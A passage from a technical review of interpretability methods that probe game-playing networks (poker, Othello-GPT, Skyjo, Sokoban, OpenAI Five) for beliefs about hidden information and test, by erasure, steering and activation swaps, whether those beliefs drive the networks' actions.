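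Control tasks need changes before they can be used for cards. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) notes that they suit properties of single words and that it is less clear how to apply them elsewhere. If one treats each combination of own card and betting sequence as a "word" and assigns it a random opposing card, a probe can in principle learn these fixed labels with 100% accuracy, but its accuracy on the real card can't exceed 75% for a queen facing a bet. A probe of a network with perfect beliefs could therefore score lower on the real task than on the control, which would make its selectivity negative. Pimentel and colleagues make a related objection for language, that fixed random tags remove the ambiguity of the real task.

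*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control that shuffles the true labels among states at the same position in a sequence, which leaves the success rate for each position unchanged. The paper uses this control because a probe could score well just by working out a state's position and predicting the success rate typical of it. In poker, one could shuffle the opponents' cards among hands with the same betting. A probe that relies only on the betting would score the same before and after the shuffle.

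Shuffling the labels among hands in which the player also holds the same card checks for leaks. The network receives identical inputs in all of these hands, so its activations can't distinguish them and the shuffle should make no difference. If the shuffle lowers the score, either the hidden card has got into the network's input or the probe is recognising games from its training data. When the data has many positions per game, the shuffle should move each game's labels as a block, because the hidden hand changes little from one move to the next. *Refit the Probe* (2026) uses this kind of control for sequences, and its control probes stayed at the score that position alone would give.

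### Limiting the probe

As the table above shows, cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely reduced accuracy on real tags but made random tags much harder to learn. Hewitt and Liang also succeeded by using fewer training examples and by penalizing large weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not reliably help.

A limited probe is less likely to have carried out a complicated inference itself, but it may miss information that the network encodes in a more complicated way. Pimentel and colleagues argue for always using the most accurate probe available, because a weak one underestimates the information present. That is right for measuring the total amount, but the data-processing inequality limits this amount to what the input holds, and a strong enough probe would find it in the input too. Comparing the same simple probe across the input, the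 layers and the untrained copy is more useful for learning what the network has computed.

Another reason to favour linear probes is that most layers of a network begin by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations, so the next layer could easily use any information that a linear probe can read. It may not actually do so. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, likewise distinguishes a state that merely carries information from one whose information the system can exploit.

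### New opponents

A probe trained on games against a few opponents may learn their habits. If one of them always discards high cards early, the probe can learn that rule from the true hands used as labels, even if the network never did. Testing the probe on games against an opponent absent from its training data shows whether it relies on rules that work only for the old opponents.

Mohan's games included 2,000 against each of three rule-based programs. The network had played against two of them during reinforcement learning, but had only imitated the third's play before reinforcement learning began. The probe was trained and tested on a mixture of games against all three. Training it on games against the first two and testing it on games against the third would have been a stronger test.

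Even a genuine estimate should score worse against an unfamiliar opponent. Suppose a network has learned that a bet means a jack one time in four, and it plays an opponent who bets every jack and every king. The correct probability is 1/2, but the network can't infer this from a single hand. An accurate probe of its estimate will still give 1/4, for an average log loss of 1.21 bits when the lowest achievable is 1 bit. The probe's output should also be compared with the belief state calculated for the opponents the network trained against.

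Retraining the probe on the new games, with the network still frozen, is more informative. If the new probe gives the correct 1/2, it has learned the opponent's betting habits from the labels, because the frozen network could not have learned them. This wouldn't prove that the first probe did the same, but it would mean that a match with the belief state isn't sufficient evidence of the network's own estimate.

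### When a probe finds nothing

A failed probe also needs a control. In one of Sion's experiments, the probe was right 2% of the time, while a baseline given the text and the model's choice was right 19.5% of the time. In a later experiment, decoding accuracy stayed at 52%, with chance at 50%, even though the method had passed its *positive controls*, which are tests on signals it should find. Sion still doesn't conclude that the model lacked the information. For a poker network, the agent's own card is a natural positive control. If a probe finds the agent's card in a layer but not the opponent's, the recording and training evidently work, and that kind of probe can't read the opponent's card from that layer. The card could still be encoded nonlinearly or in another layer.

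## What have probes found in trained game players?

No published study seems to have trained a network on poker from rewards alone and then probed it for the opponent's cards, which is the experiment most relevant to bluffing. Some of the closest studies probed networks trained to predict moves in recorded or simulated games. When such a network gives a bet a high probability, it is predicting what a player would do, and it receives no reward if an opponent folds. Other studies probed networks that learned from rewards, but either the games had no betting or the researchers looked for something other than an opponent's cards.

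### The board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known probing result comes from Othello, a game with no hidden information. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc flips every opposing disc in a straight line between it and another disc of its own colour, so one move can change squares on the far side of the board.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves such as "A4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to predict the next legal move, and in the main version, the training games consisted of randomly chosen legal moves. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg contrast this with programs that learn to win. Othello-GPT's training did not reward good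 moves over bad ones.

Li and colleagues probed the network for the contents of each square: empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong 20.4% of the time. Probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time, and they failed on a copy of the network with random weights. The moves determine the position exactly, so the input already held this information, but training had put it into a form that a small probe could extract.

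The researchers also altered the activations until the probe's output matched a different board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the new board, even when no legal game could reach that board. Its predictions evidently depended on the information the probe decoded, or on something closely tied to it.

The linear probes failed because of the labels. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and Nanda and colleagues found that it encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether the disc is black. Let $s$ be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player to move and −1 for an opposing disc, and let $m$ be +1 when it is Black's turn and −1 when it is White's. With +1 for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is

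$$c = s \times m$$

No weighted sum of $s$ and $m$ equals their product, so a linear probe for colour fails even when both signals are perfectly clear. Linear probes were almost perfectly accurate when discs were labelled "mine" and "theirs". Reversing a disc's owner along the direction the probe had learned could also change the predicted moves to match the edited board.

A probe could miss a poker network's estimates for the same reason. The network might encode how likely the opponent's card is to beat its own, which is what matters for a call, without encoding which card the opponent holds. A linear probe for "the opponent holds a king" could then do badly even if the network's estimate is excellent.

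Later work has mostly supported the original finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models on Othello and linked their internal features to the board without labelled examples, with up to 99% accuracy. The models had also learned similar features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the standard account, in which the network first updates its model of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. According to the same paper, earlier researchers found a linear board representation even in single-layer networks, and found that it grows stronger with depth.

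*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) objects that the probing studies don't explain why the board representation arises. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) raises a more serious problem by testing whether the network treats positions consistently. Two openings that lead to the same board allow the same continuations, so a network that tracks the board should treat them alike, and it should distinguish openings that lead to different boards. A version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games did poorly on both tests, and failed to treat alike most pairs of openings that reach the same board. When the researchers forced moves other than those the network preferred, this version failed immediately, while a version trained on random games remained almost perfect.

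Good answers don't guarantee a coherent internal state in other settings either. The same paper tested GPT-4 on logic puzzles about seating arrangements. GPT-4 solved every puzzle but scored 0.21 and 0.56 on the two consistency measures, where a true model of the puzzle would score 1.

Records of skilled poker resemble the championship games more than the random ones, because the players chose moves to win. A network trained mostly on sensible play may be able to predict it from common patterns, without tracking the full state that would let it handle strange positions.

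### Hand strength in a poker transformer

Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, applied the Othello approach to six-player Texas hold'em. They trained a network with the design of GPT-2, an early language model, on more than two million simulated hands written out as text. The simulated players acted on their estimated chances of winning and on randomly assigned habits, including how often they bluffed. The network learned to fill in missing parts of the records. It never played for chips, so any bluffs it predicts are those of the simulated players.

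The researchers first probed for hand rank (categories such as a high card, a pair or two pairs). A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. They then trained a nonlinear probe to predict *equity*, a hand's chance of winning as estimated by simulation. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated values, which means they explained about 35% of the variation. Both signals were strongest in the early layers and weaker in later ones.

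The player's own cards and the shared cards on the table determine hand rank, so a nonlinear probe could work it out from little more than a copy of those cards. The linear score is more informative, because whether two cards form a pair depends on both cards together. But even a linear probe could partly predict hand rank from the number of shared cards, since pairs become more common as more cards appear. Kamel and colleagues report no probe of the raw input or of an untrained network, so it is hard to say how much the network contributed.

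Equity looks more like a belief because it depends on the opponents' cards. For this probe, the researchers masked every private card except one player's. But if the simulations dealt the opponents random cards, equity depends only on the visible cards. A player with a pair of aces has high equity against random hands whatever the others have bet. A test for inference about opponents would use a target equity that accounts for the betting, keep the visible cards fixed, and check whether the decoded equity falls after a large raise.

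In the poker network the signal is strongest near the input, which also suggests that much of it is a re-encoding of the visible hand. In Othello-GPT, by contrast, the board representation strengthens with depth, as one would expect if successive layers compute it. Kamel and colleagues suggest that the poker network's deeper layers discard details that don't help with prediction. If they are right, the network's final predictions depend less on hand strength than one would infer from the headline accuracies.

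Kamel and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect beliefs about hidden cards. If $z$ is the hidden state, $h$ the record so far and $x$ the next item in it, the best prediction is

$$p(x \mid h) = \sum_z p(x \mid z, h)\, p(z \mid h)$$

The last factor in the formula is the belief state, and the researchers conclude that the network must carry at least that much information. The formula doesn't require this, because different beliefs can produce the same prediction. Suppose a player bets half the time when holding a jack or a king, and never when holding a queen. A forecaster who considers the jack and king equally likely predicts a bet with probability 1/2, and so does one who gives the jack probability 1/4 and the king 3/4.

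The argument is stronger for record entries that show cards at the end of a hand, because predicting those entries means predicting the hidden cards. But the records also list the private cards when they are dealt. If the network could see those earlier entries during training, it could predict the later ones by copying. The researchers had to mask the other players' cards for the equity probe, which suggests that the records normally contained them.

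The appendix to Kamel and colleagues' paper describes probes for an opponent's range of hands, and edits along the directions those probes find, but gives no results for either. The paper also doesn't report a probe for the simulated players' bluffing frequency, which a good forecaster would want to estimate. Such a probe has some precedent in work they cite on a chess network that had learned to estimate the players' skill as well as the position.

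### An opponent's card in language models

Sobotka and colleagues probed for an opponent's card in three-player Kuhn poker, a card game with up to three rounds of betting. The players were general-purpose language models (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss) given instructions for the game. The researchers recorded activations from the middle layers at the last word of the prompt, just before the model chose an action. Linear probes on these activations predicted an opponent's card better than random guessing, always naming the most common card, or asking the models directly.

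The decoded estimates responded to new evidence less well as a hand went on. By the third turn, when the record of play was still short, the correlation between their changes and the changes Bayes' rule prescribes had dropped to less than half its initial value.

These models hadn't learned the game from its rewards, so whatever they encode about the opponent's card comes from general training on text and from the prompt. Sobotka and colleagues' raw-input results don't cover the poker card. Since the prompt contains the full betting history, a probe might have learned for itself what large bets imply about the cards.

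### Memory in mazes and on mountains

Rewards can make a network retain information about hidden facts, at least when no opponent is involved. Lambrechts and Bolland trained *recurrent* networks, which update a memory after each observation, to estimate the value of actions. In one task, the T-maze, an agent walks down a corridor and must turn towards a treasure at the end. Only its first observation shows which way to turn, so it has to remember that observation until it turns.

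The researchers estimated the mutual information between the network's memory and the belief state. Both this information and the *return*, the total reward with later rewards discounted, rose during training.

| Task | Linear correlation of information with return | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T-maze, 50 steps | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-maze, 100 steps | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| T-maze, 50 steps, with random movements | 0.55 | 0.64 |
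| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| Mountain Hike, unknown orientation | 0.60 | 0.62 |

In Mountain Hike, the agent tries to reach a summit but observes only a noisy measure of its altitude. In the harder version, it also doesn't know which way it is facing.

These correlations don't show that the information caused the better performance. Training increases both, so they would rise together even if neither affected the other. But the types of recurrent network that retained more information also tended to perform better, which makes a causal connection more plausible.

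The total amount of information a network's memory holds about the state can also mislead. The 50-step maze has 102 possible states, 51 positions in each of two layouts, so knowing the state completely takes $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5. Position accounts for 5.67 of those bits and the layout for only one. No network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum return, but a memory could hold 5 bits about position and nothing about where the treasure is. In this task, an agent that reliably turns towards the treasure must have remembered the layout, because nothing at the junction reveals it. Kuhn poker has no equivalent behavioural test, because an agent can misread its card and still bluff at the correct rate.

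Lambrechts and Bolland then added variables that drifted at random and did not affect the reward. The agent received noisy observations of these variables along with its useful observations. As training went on, the agent's memory held more information about the relevant part of the state and less about the irrelevant variables. This continued long after the agent had reached the best possible policy.

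With four irrelevant variables in the T-maze, however, the memory still held more information about them than about the maze. The researchers attribute this to entropy, which is far higher for four continually drifting numbers than for a position in a corridor. An analyst who ranked facts by how much information the memory held about them would therefore have ranked the irrelevant variables first.

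These results suggest that rewards encourage a poker network to retain whatever helps it predict the opponent's cards, but that traces of facts that don't affect good play can also remain. They don't show that a network will learn to read bets, because no opponent chooses the maze's layout to mislead the agent, and the maze's belief state doesn't depend on anybody's policy.

### Hidden cards in rummy and Skyjo

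The rummy network from the previous section comes closer, since its opponent holds private cards. Mohan's probe ranked the opponent's cards somewhat better than card counting did, but without a raw-input control, this doesn't show that the network had inferred anything. Before learning from rewards, the network also imitated a search program that tracks the opponent's draws and discards, so the probe may be detecting something the network copied from that program.

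Mohan also trained a version without the imitation stage. It improved more slowly at first but played about as well after 7,000 training updates. Probing that version would show whether rewards alone produce the same signal, but Mohan reports probe results only for the main network. Both opponents in the reward stage were simple programs with almost the same strategy, so the network would have gained little from learning how different players' discards reflect their hands.

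Haile (2026), in *SkyNet*, studied the card game Skyjo. Each player starts with a grid of 12 face-down cards and tries to end with the lowest total. Players draw, replace and turn over cards without first looking at the hidden ones. Haile compared two agents based on MuZero, a method that learns a model of the game and searches ahead with it, so neither agent is model-free. The second agent, SkyNet, also learned to predict who would win and in what order the players would finish. It received a signal, called *ego conditioning*, that indicates whose point of view to take.

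Haile trained linear probes on the agents' internal states at 44,179 decisions from 150 games and scored them with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than the average, and negative for anything worse. SkyNet's state with ego conditioning scored 0.168 for the total of the opponent's face-down cards and 0.076 for the total of the agent's own. Neither the baseline's state nor SkyNet's state before ego conditioning scored above 0 for either total.

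Haile interprets this as evidence that the extra training makes the network retain traces of hidden information that the baseline discards. But the number of face-down cards could also explain the 0.168, because it is visible and predicts their total well. The average card in the deck is worth about 5.1, so ten hidden cards should total about 51 and two about 10. SkyNet's state also encoded the number of face-down cards better than the baseline's did, with an $R^2$ of 0.845 against 0.748. Haile reports no probe on the raw input that would rule out this explanation.

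The probe's failure on the baseline is also only weak evidence that the baseline lacks the information. A suitably regularized probe with nothing to find should score about zero. For the true difference in the players' scores, the baseline's probe scored −1.06, meaning its mean squared error was about twice that of always guessing the average. It had probably fitted peculiarities of its training games, because it had 512 numbers per position to work with but only 150 separate games, and hidden totals change slowly within a game.

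SkyNet played better than the baseline, winning 75.3% of 1,000 games against it at the best checkpoint. When Haile switched off the ego conditioning in the same agent, the full version won 81.1% of games against the reduced one. So the ego conditioning matters for play, but switching it off removes everything it contributes, not just the traces of hidden cards.

Skyjo is a poor test of reading an opponent. Nobody has looked at the face-down cards, so the opponent's moves contain no private information about them. Even a perfect estimate of those cards would come from counting the cards already seen. In poker, by contrast, a bet is informative because the bettor has seen their hand.

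### Probes of agents in video games

Some of the largest agents that researchers have probed play video games. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag from screen images and the game's points. Two teams try to carry off each other's flag, and each agent sees only its own view of the map. The researchers trained linear probes on the agents' internal states to predict 200 yes-or-no facts from the game engine, such as whether the agent had recently seen a teammate.

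Probes decoded whether both flags were away from their bases with an AUC of 0.91, compared with 0.70 for an agent trained by plain self-play. An agent often can't see both flags at once, so knowing this may require memory or inference. A single neuron was active only when a teammate was carrying the flag, though early in training the same information was spread over many neurons. The comparison between agents shows that training methods differ in what they make easy to decode, but it doesn't show how well a probe could have decoded the same fact from the recent images.

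*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (2021) includes that comparison. The researchers probed for 44 features of the game, using a linear probe on the raw observations and both a linear and a nonlinear probe on the agent's memory. Comparing the two linear probes shows which facts are easier or harder to decode from the agent's memory than from its input. In both studies, an agent counts as having "knowledge" of a fact when a linear probe can decode it accurately enough, whether or not the agent uses it.

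OpenAI Five, which played the team game Dota 2, learned from rewards by self-play. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small nonlinear networks to predict future events from its memory. They labelled each moment by how soon an event, such as the destruction of a tower, would follow:

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\ x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next frame and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1. The chosen $\gamma$ gives an event two minutes away a label of about 0.37. Training used 34-second pieces of games, so the predictor's own output at the end of a piece replaced the missing label for events after it.

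Raiman and colleagues found evidence of plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In a match against the world champions, their predictor indicated an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the next game, it predicted an attack on another tower, then dropped that prediction when an enemy came to defend it. Predictions of objectives for the agent's own team stopped improving fairly early in training, while those for the enemy team improved until the end.

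Those predictions about the enemy are the closest this study comes to a belief about an opponent. But they concern future events, not facts currently hidden from the agent, and visible positions may be enough to make them, since a team already walking towards a tower is likely to attack it. Raiman and colleagues don't report a comparison with predictions made from the raw observations. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the prediction of who would win slightly influenced the agent's own learning. The other predictors learned without changing the agent, so their training didn't put the information they used into it.

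### The missing poker experiment

Work on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with hints in which each player sees everyone's cards but their own, mostly builds beliefs into agents instead of probing for them. *Learned Belief Search* uses a separate network to model the hidden cards. *Theory of Mind for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Hanabi* (2021) gives the agent an explicit estimate of its own hand and lets it simulate other players' estimates of their own hands. There appear to be no probes of the activations of an ordinary Hanabi policy or of DeepNash, which plays Stratego. Perolat and colleagues illustrate DeepNash's bluffs only through the moves it played.

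The studies of games with hidden information each lack at least one part of the experiment.

| Study | How the network learned | Does the game have betting? | Did the probe predict an opponent's cards? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kamel and colleagues | Filling in records of hands | Yes | No |
| Sobotka and colleagues | General training on text | Yes | Yes |
| Mohan | Imitation, then rewards | No | Yes |
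| Haile | Rewards, with search | No | Only their total |
| Lambrechts and Bolland | Rewards | No | No, there is no opponent |

The missing experiment could be run on a small system. Nobody appears to have probed the DQN agent that Začiragić and colleagues trained on Leduc poker. That agent learned from rewards, had no belief module and often raised with weak cards. Its opponent's policy was a table of probabilities, so a researcher could calculate the correct belief state at every decision and compare it with what a probe decodes.

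## How can one test whether decoded information drives the action?

A probe may decode a hidden card perfectly from a network even if the network's bets don't depend on that information. To test whether the bets depend on it, an experimenter has to change that information inside the network, keep everything else the same, and see whether the action changes.

### A network that ignores what it carries

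Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, describe a network that adds three digits and is small enough to check by hand. It receives $x$, $y$ and $z$ and computes three internal values:

$$h_1 = x + y, \qquad h_2 = x + y + z, \qquad h_3 = z$$

A probe can decode information that the network doesn't use. The output is $0 \cdot h_1 + 1 \cdot h_2 + 0 \cdot h_3$. A probe can read $x+y$ from $h_1$ and $z$ from $h_3$ without error, but $h_1$ and $h_3$ have output weights of zero, so an experimenter can set them to anything and the network will still give the right sum.

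The network does use the digit $z$, because $z$ also enters $h_2$. Changing $z$ in the input changes the output, while changing the copy in $h_3$ does not. So a claim that a network uses some information has to specify which copy of that information it uses.

A network can also carry information that it uses nowhere. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, give an example whose activations consist of two independent numbers, $M$ and $Z$, and whose output is the sign of $Z$. A probe that copies the first number decodes $M$ exactly, although $M$ has no effect on the output. They define use by intervention. A system with output $f$ uses $M$ if, for some pair of values $m_1$ and $m_2$,

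$$P(f \mid do(M = m_1)) \neq P(f \mid do(M = m_2))$$

Here $do(M = m_1)$ means that the experimenter sets $M$ to $m_1$, rather than waiting for a case where $M$ happens to have that value. The difference matters in poker, where a network that folds to large bets will fold more often against kings, and a probe's estimate of the opponent's card will also change with bet size. The estimate and the folds will be correlated even if the estimate doesn't influence the folds.

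### Erasing a variable

One intervention is to delete the information that a probe finds and measure how much worse the network then performs. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) applied this to BERT, a language network that predicts words from their context.

They first trained a linear probe to predict a property of each word, such as its part of speech. They then used a projection $P$ to remove from the activations $h$ everything the probe responded to, so that $WPh = 0$, where $W$ is the probe's weight matrix. They trained a new probe on what remained, removed what it responded to, and repeated this until a new probe did little better than always giving the most common answer. Finally, they passed the reduced activations to the rest of the network and checked its word predictions.

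Deleting many directions will damage a network whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues deleted the same number of random directions as a control. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy | Accuracy of the most common answer | Words correct after erasure | Words correct after random deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 13.2% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
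| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 31.8% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Erasing information about parts of speech did far more harm than random deletion. Erasing information about where phrases start did no harm, although a probe could decode it well. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure, but six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

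Erasing a property can also remove other information that correlates with it. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the network the true labels back and retrained its last step. This restored most of the lost accuracy for parts of speech, but less for grammatical relations between words, where the procedure had deleted 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions.

The finding about phrases applies to words that BERT could see. When Elazar and colleagues hid each word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random deletion did. They also suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries in a layer before the one where they erased them. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) therefore erases a property at one layer and measures the effect on later layers as well as on the task.

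Erasing information about the agent's card from a poker network would show whether its bets depend on that information. It wouldn't distinguish a bluff from a misjudged hand, because the bluffing policy and the misreading policy would both lose the ability to bet different cards at different rates. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to replace one card with another.

### Adding a probe's direction

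If the experimenter adds $w_k$, a linear probe's weights for answer $k$, to the activations, the probe's score for that answer becomes

$$w_k \cdot (h + w_k) + b_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k + \lVert w_k \rVert^2$$

so the probe now favours answer $k$ more strongly. The rest of the network then runs on the altered activations. Researchers call this *steering*. The experimenter also has to choose how large a multiple of $w_k$ to add, since too little may do nothing and too much may disrupt the network.

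A nonlinear probe has no single direction to add to the activations. In *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior*, Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues (2022) instead change the activations in small steps, each moving the probe's output closer to the desired answer. The edits to Othello-GPT's board described earlier worked this way.

Tucker and colleagues tried the method on simulated cars that had learned from rewards to drive through an intersection. Each car received its own location and the contents of the eight surrounding squares, and chose to go or stop. After training, the cars collided less than 1% of the time. When the researchers hid all nearby cars from one car, only 86% of trials with two cars ended without a collision. They then edited the blinded car's activations so that a probe correctly detected the other car, and this prevented collisions.

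The cars had no belief module, and their decisions depended on information that a probe could decode. The information was simple, though, because a car can normally see its neighbours and doesn't have to infer anything from their behaviour. In poker terms, it is more like the agent's own card than the opponent's.

### Swapping in activations from another deal

An experimenter can also replace part of the network's activations on one input with those recorded on another, instead of adding a direction. Geiger and colleagues call this an *interchange intervention*. They illustrate it with a network that adds three digits and may store the sum of the first two at some location $L$.

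Suppose the network receives 1, 2 and 3, and the experimenter replaces the activations at $L$ with those recorded for 4, 5 and 6. If $L$ stores the sum of the first two digits and the output uses it, the network should return 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output ignores $L$, the network will still return 6. If $L$ stores the sum of all three digits and alone determines the output, the network will return 15. The swap tests both what $L$ stores and whether the network uses it. The prediction must hold for every pair of inputs to establish the hypothesis fully.

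Swapping in activations from another real input requires neither a probe nor a choice of how far to shift the activations. But in a network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, swapping a whole layer always produces the other input's output, so the test cannot show what the layer stores. A swap is informative if it replaces only part of a layer, or if the network has other routes to the output, such as a memory or connections that skip layers.

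### Swapping cards in the two Kuhn players

In Kuhn poker, the bluffing policy identifies a jack correctly, while the misreading policy misreads one jack in three as a king. If the misreading happened midway through the network, a probe on an early layer would find a jack in both policies, even in hands that the misreading policy plays as kings. The test should therefore examine the later state that determines the bet, which would encode a jack in a bluff and a king in a misjudged hand.

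In the equilibrium at $a = 1/6$, the first player opens with a bet 1/6 of the time with a jack, never with a queen and 1/2 of the time with a king. The experimenter deals the agent a jack and replaces the later state with one recorded when it held a king. The table shows what should happen in each policy.

| Policy | Card encoded before the swap | Share of jack hands | Betting rate before | Betting rate after |
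| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bluffing | Jack | All | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Misreading | Jack | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Misreading | King | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Averaged over all jacks, the swap raises the betting rate from 1/6 to 1/2 in both policies. This shows that the state affects the bet, but telling the two policies apart requires looking at individual hands. In the bluffing policy, the betting rate should rise from 1/6 to 1/2 on every jack hand. In the misreading policy, it should rise from 0 to 1/2 on two thirds of jack hands and stay at 1/2 on the rest, because their state already encoded a king.

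A policy network outputs its action probabilities directly, so the experimenter can read them from single hands, as long as any internal noise stays fixed. The test also works at $a = 1/3$, where no record of play can separate the two policies. At this value, the swap should raise the bluffing policy's probability of betting from 1/3 to 1 on every jack hand, while the misreading policy's probability should already be 1 on a third of its jack hands before the swap.

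If the network has connections that skip layers, the early copy of the card may reach the output by another route. The experimenter can test for this by putting a jack in the early state and a king in the later one, then swapping them. If the bets always follow the later state, that state guides the action. Without this check, a probe on a later layer might find a jack that a skip connection merely carried along, and an analyst would call the bet a bluff when it depended on a king.

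Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that an intervention can also show that a component matters without showing what it does. Replacing a jack state with a king state might raise the betting rate only by making the network more likely to put chips in the pot in general. They recommend deriving predictions that differ between the competing explanations.

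Kuhn poker offers a good test. At $a = 1/6$, a player with a queen never opens with a bet, but after checking they call a bet half the time. Replacing a jack state with a queen state should therefore lower the bluffing policy's opening bets from 1/6 to 0 and raise its calls from 0 to 1/2. Increasing a general readiness to put chips in the pot would instead raise both rates.

The lookup table would pass this test too, because replacing the jack's row label with the queen's changes the bets and calls in the same way. The swap shows that the card's identity controls the action, but it doesn't show that the network ranks the cards.

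A larger deck allows a test of whether the network represents card strength on a common scale. In 52-card Leduc, an experimenter could use half the ranks to find the direction in which activations change as the card gets stronger, then add that direction to the activations for hands with the other ranks. If the network then plays those cards as if they were stronger, it probably has a common scale, because a table of unrelated labels has no such direction.

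### Editing a Sokoban agent's plans

The most thorough test of this kind on a model-free agent used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make the puzzle unsolvable.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained over 250 million moves to push four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Its network has no component for looking ahead. It has three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move, and each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square.

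The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would later step onto each square and whether it would later push a box off it. For both, the possible answers were the four directions and "never". Each probe had only 160 weights and received only the 32 numbers for one square, yet these probes did much better than probes on the raw board. The predictions for all 64 squares form a map of the agent's intended route.

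When the researchers made the agent stand still for five moves, its network ran 15 more times. With this extra computation, the decoded routes predicted the agent's later actions more accurately.

To test whether the map guides the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the desired direction to one square at the start of the long route. In formal terms, if $g_{x,y}$ holds the 32 numbers for a square and $w_k$ is the probe's vector for answer $k$, the edit is

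$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers repeated the "never" edits at every move, and the directional edit until the agent had carried it out. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels where the agent had two routes and 200 where a box did. As a control, they used vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar length.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vectors |
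| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well in most conditions. Their results for the agent's route also varied across five sets of vectors, with standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points. With only two routes available, anything that spoils the short one may send the agent along the long one, so a success doesn't always mean that the edit gave the agent a new plan.

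The result for boxes in the third layer is the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there. The directional edit also changed only one square of the long route, and the agent computed the rest. In the examples Bush and colleagues illustrate, the decoded map changed to show the whole new route.

They also report that the maps became accurate at about the same stage of training as the agent began to solve more levels when given extra time. This is weaker evidence than the edits, because training could improve both the maps and the agent's use of extra time without one causing the other.

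The study shows that an agent trained only on rewards can develop internal information that a linear probe can read and that guides the agent over many moves. But in Sokoban the whole board is visible, and the decoded information concerns the agent's own future moves, so the result doesn't show that a poker network acts on an estimate of other players' cards.

### Language models that underuse decoded beliefs

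Sobotka and colleagues also tested whether the language models described earlier act on their estimates of an opponent. They used three-player Kuhn poker, matrix games and The Chameleon. In a matrix game, both players choose A or B at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs. The model played many rounds against one opponent, which chose A with a fixed probability that the model wasn't told. In The Chameleon, every player but one knows a secret word. All the players give a one-word clue, and the group then tries to identify the player who doesn't know the word.

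The researchers steered the models by adding a probe's weights to their activations. In matrix games they steered towards a different opponent strategy, and in poker towards a stronger opposing card. They counted a trial as a success if steering moved the model's action probabilities closer to those it gave when the targeted fact was true, so steering with no effect should succeed about half the time.

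In matrix games, steering succeeded in around 70% of trials. In poker, steering gpt-oss succeeded in about 50%, the level expected by chance. Results in The Chameleon were also at chance, but the researchers had no trained probe for the secret word and used the model's own representations of the words instead. Those representations had predicted the secret word poorly, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the models use an estimate of it.

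In the poker comparison, the target came from games in which the opponent really held the stronger card and played accordingly, so the opponent's bets could be different too. Steering changed the model's activations but not the record of bets. A model might therefore respond correctly to a changed estimate of the card and still not match its behaviour after a different series of bets.

Sobotka and colleagues also calculated the payoffs the models could have received in matrix games by always choosing the best response to the decoded belief. These payoffs would have been higher than those from the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. For Llama 3.1, this strategy would have achieved 96% of the possible improvement on the model's own play, which had covered only 34% of the distance between random and optimal play.

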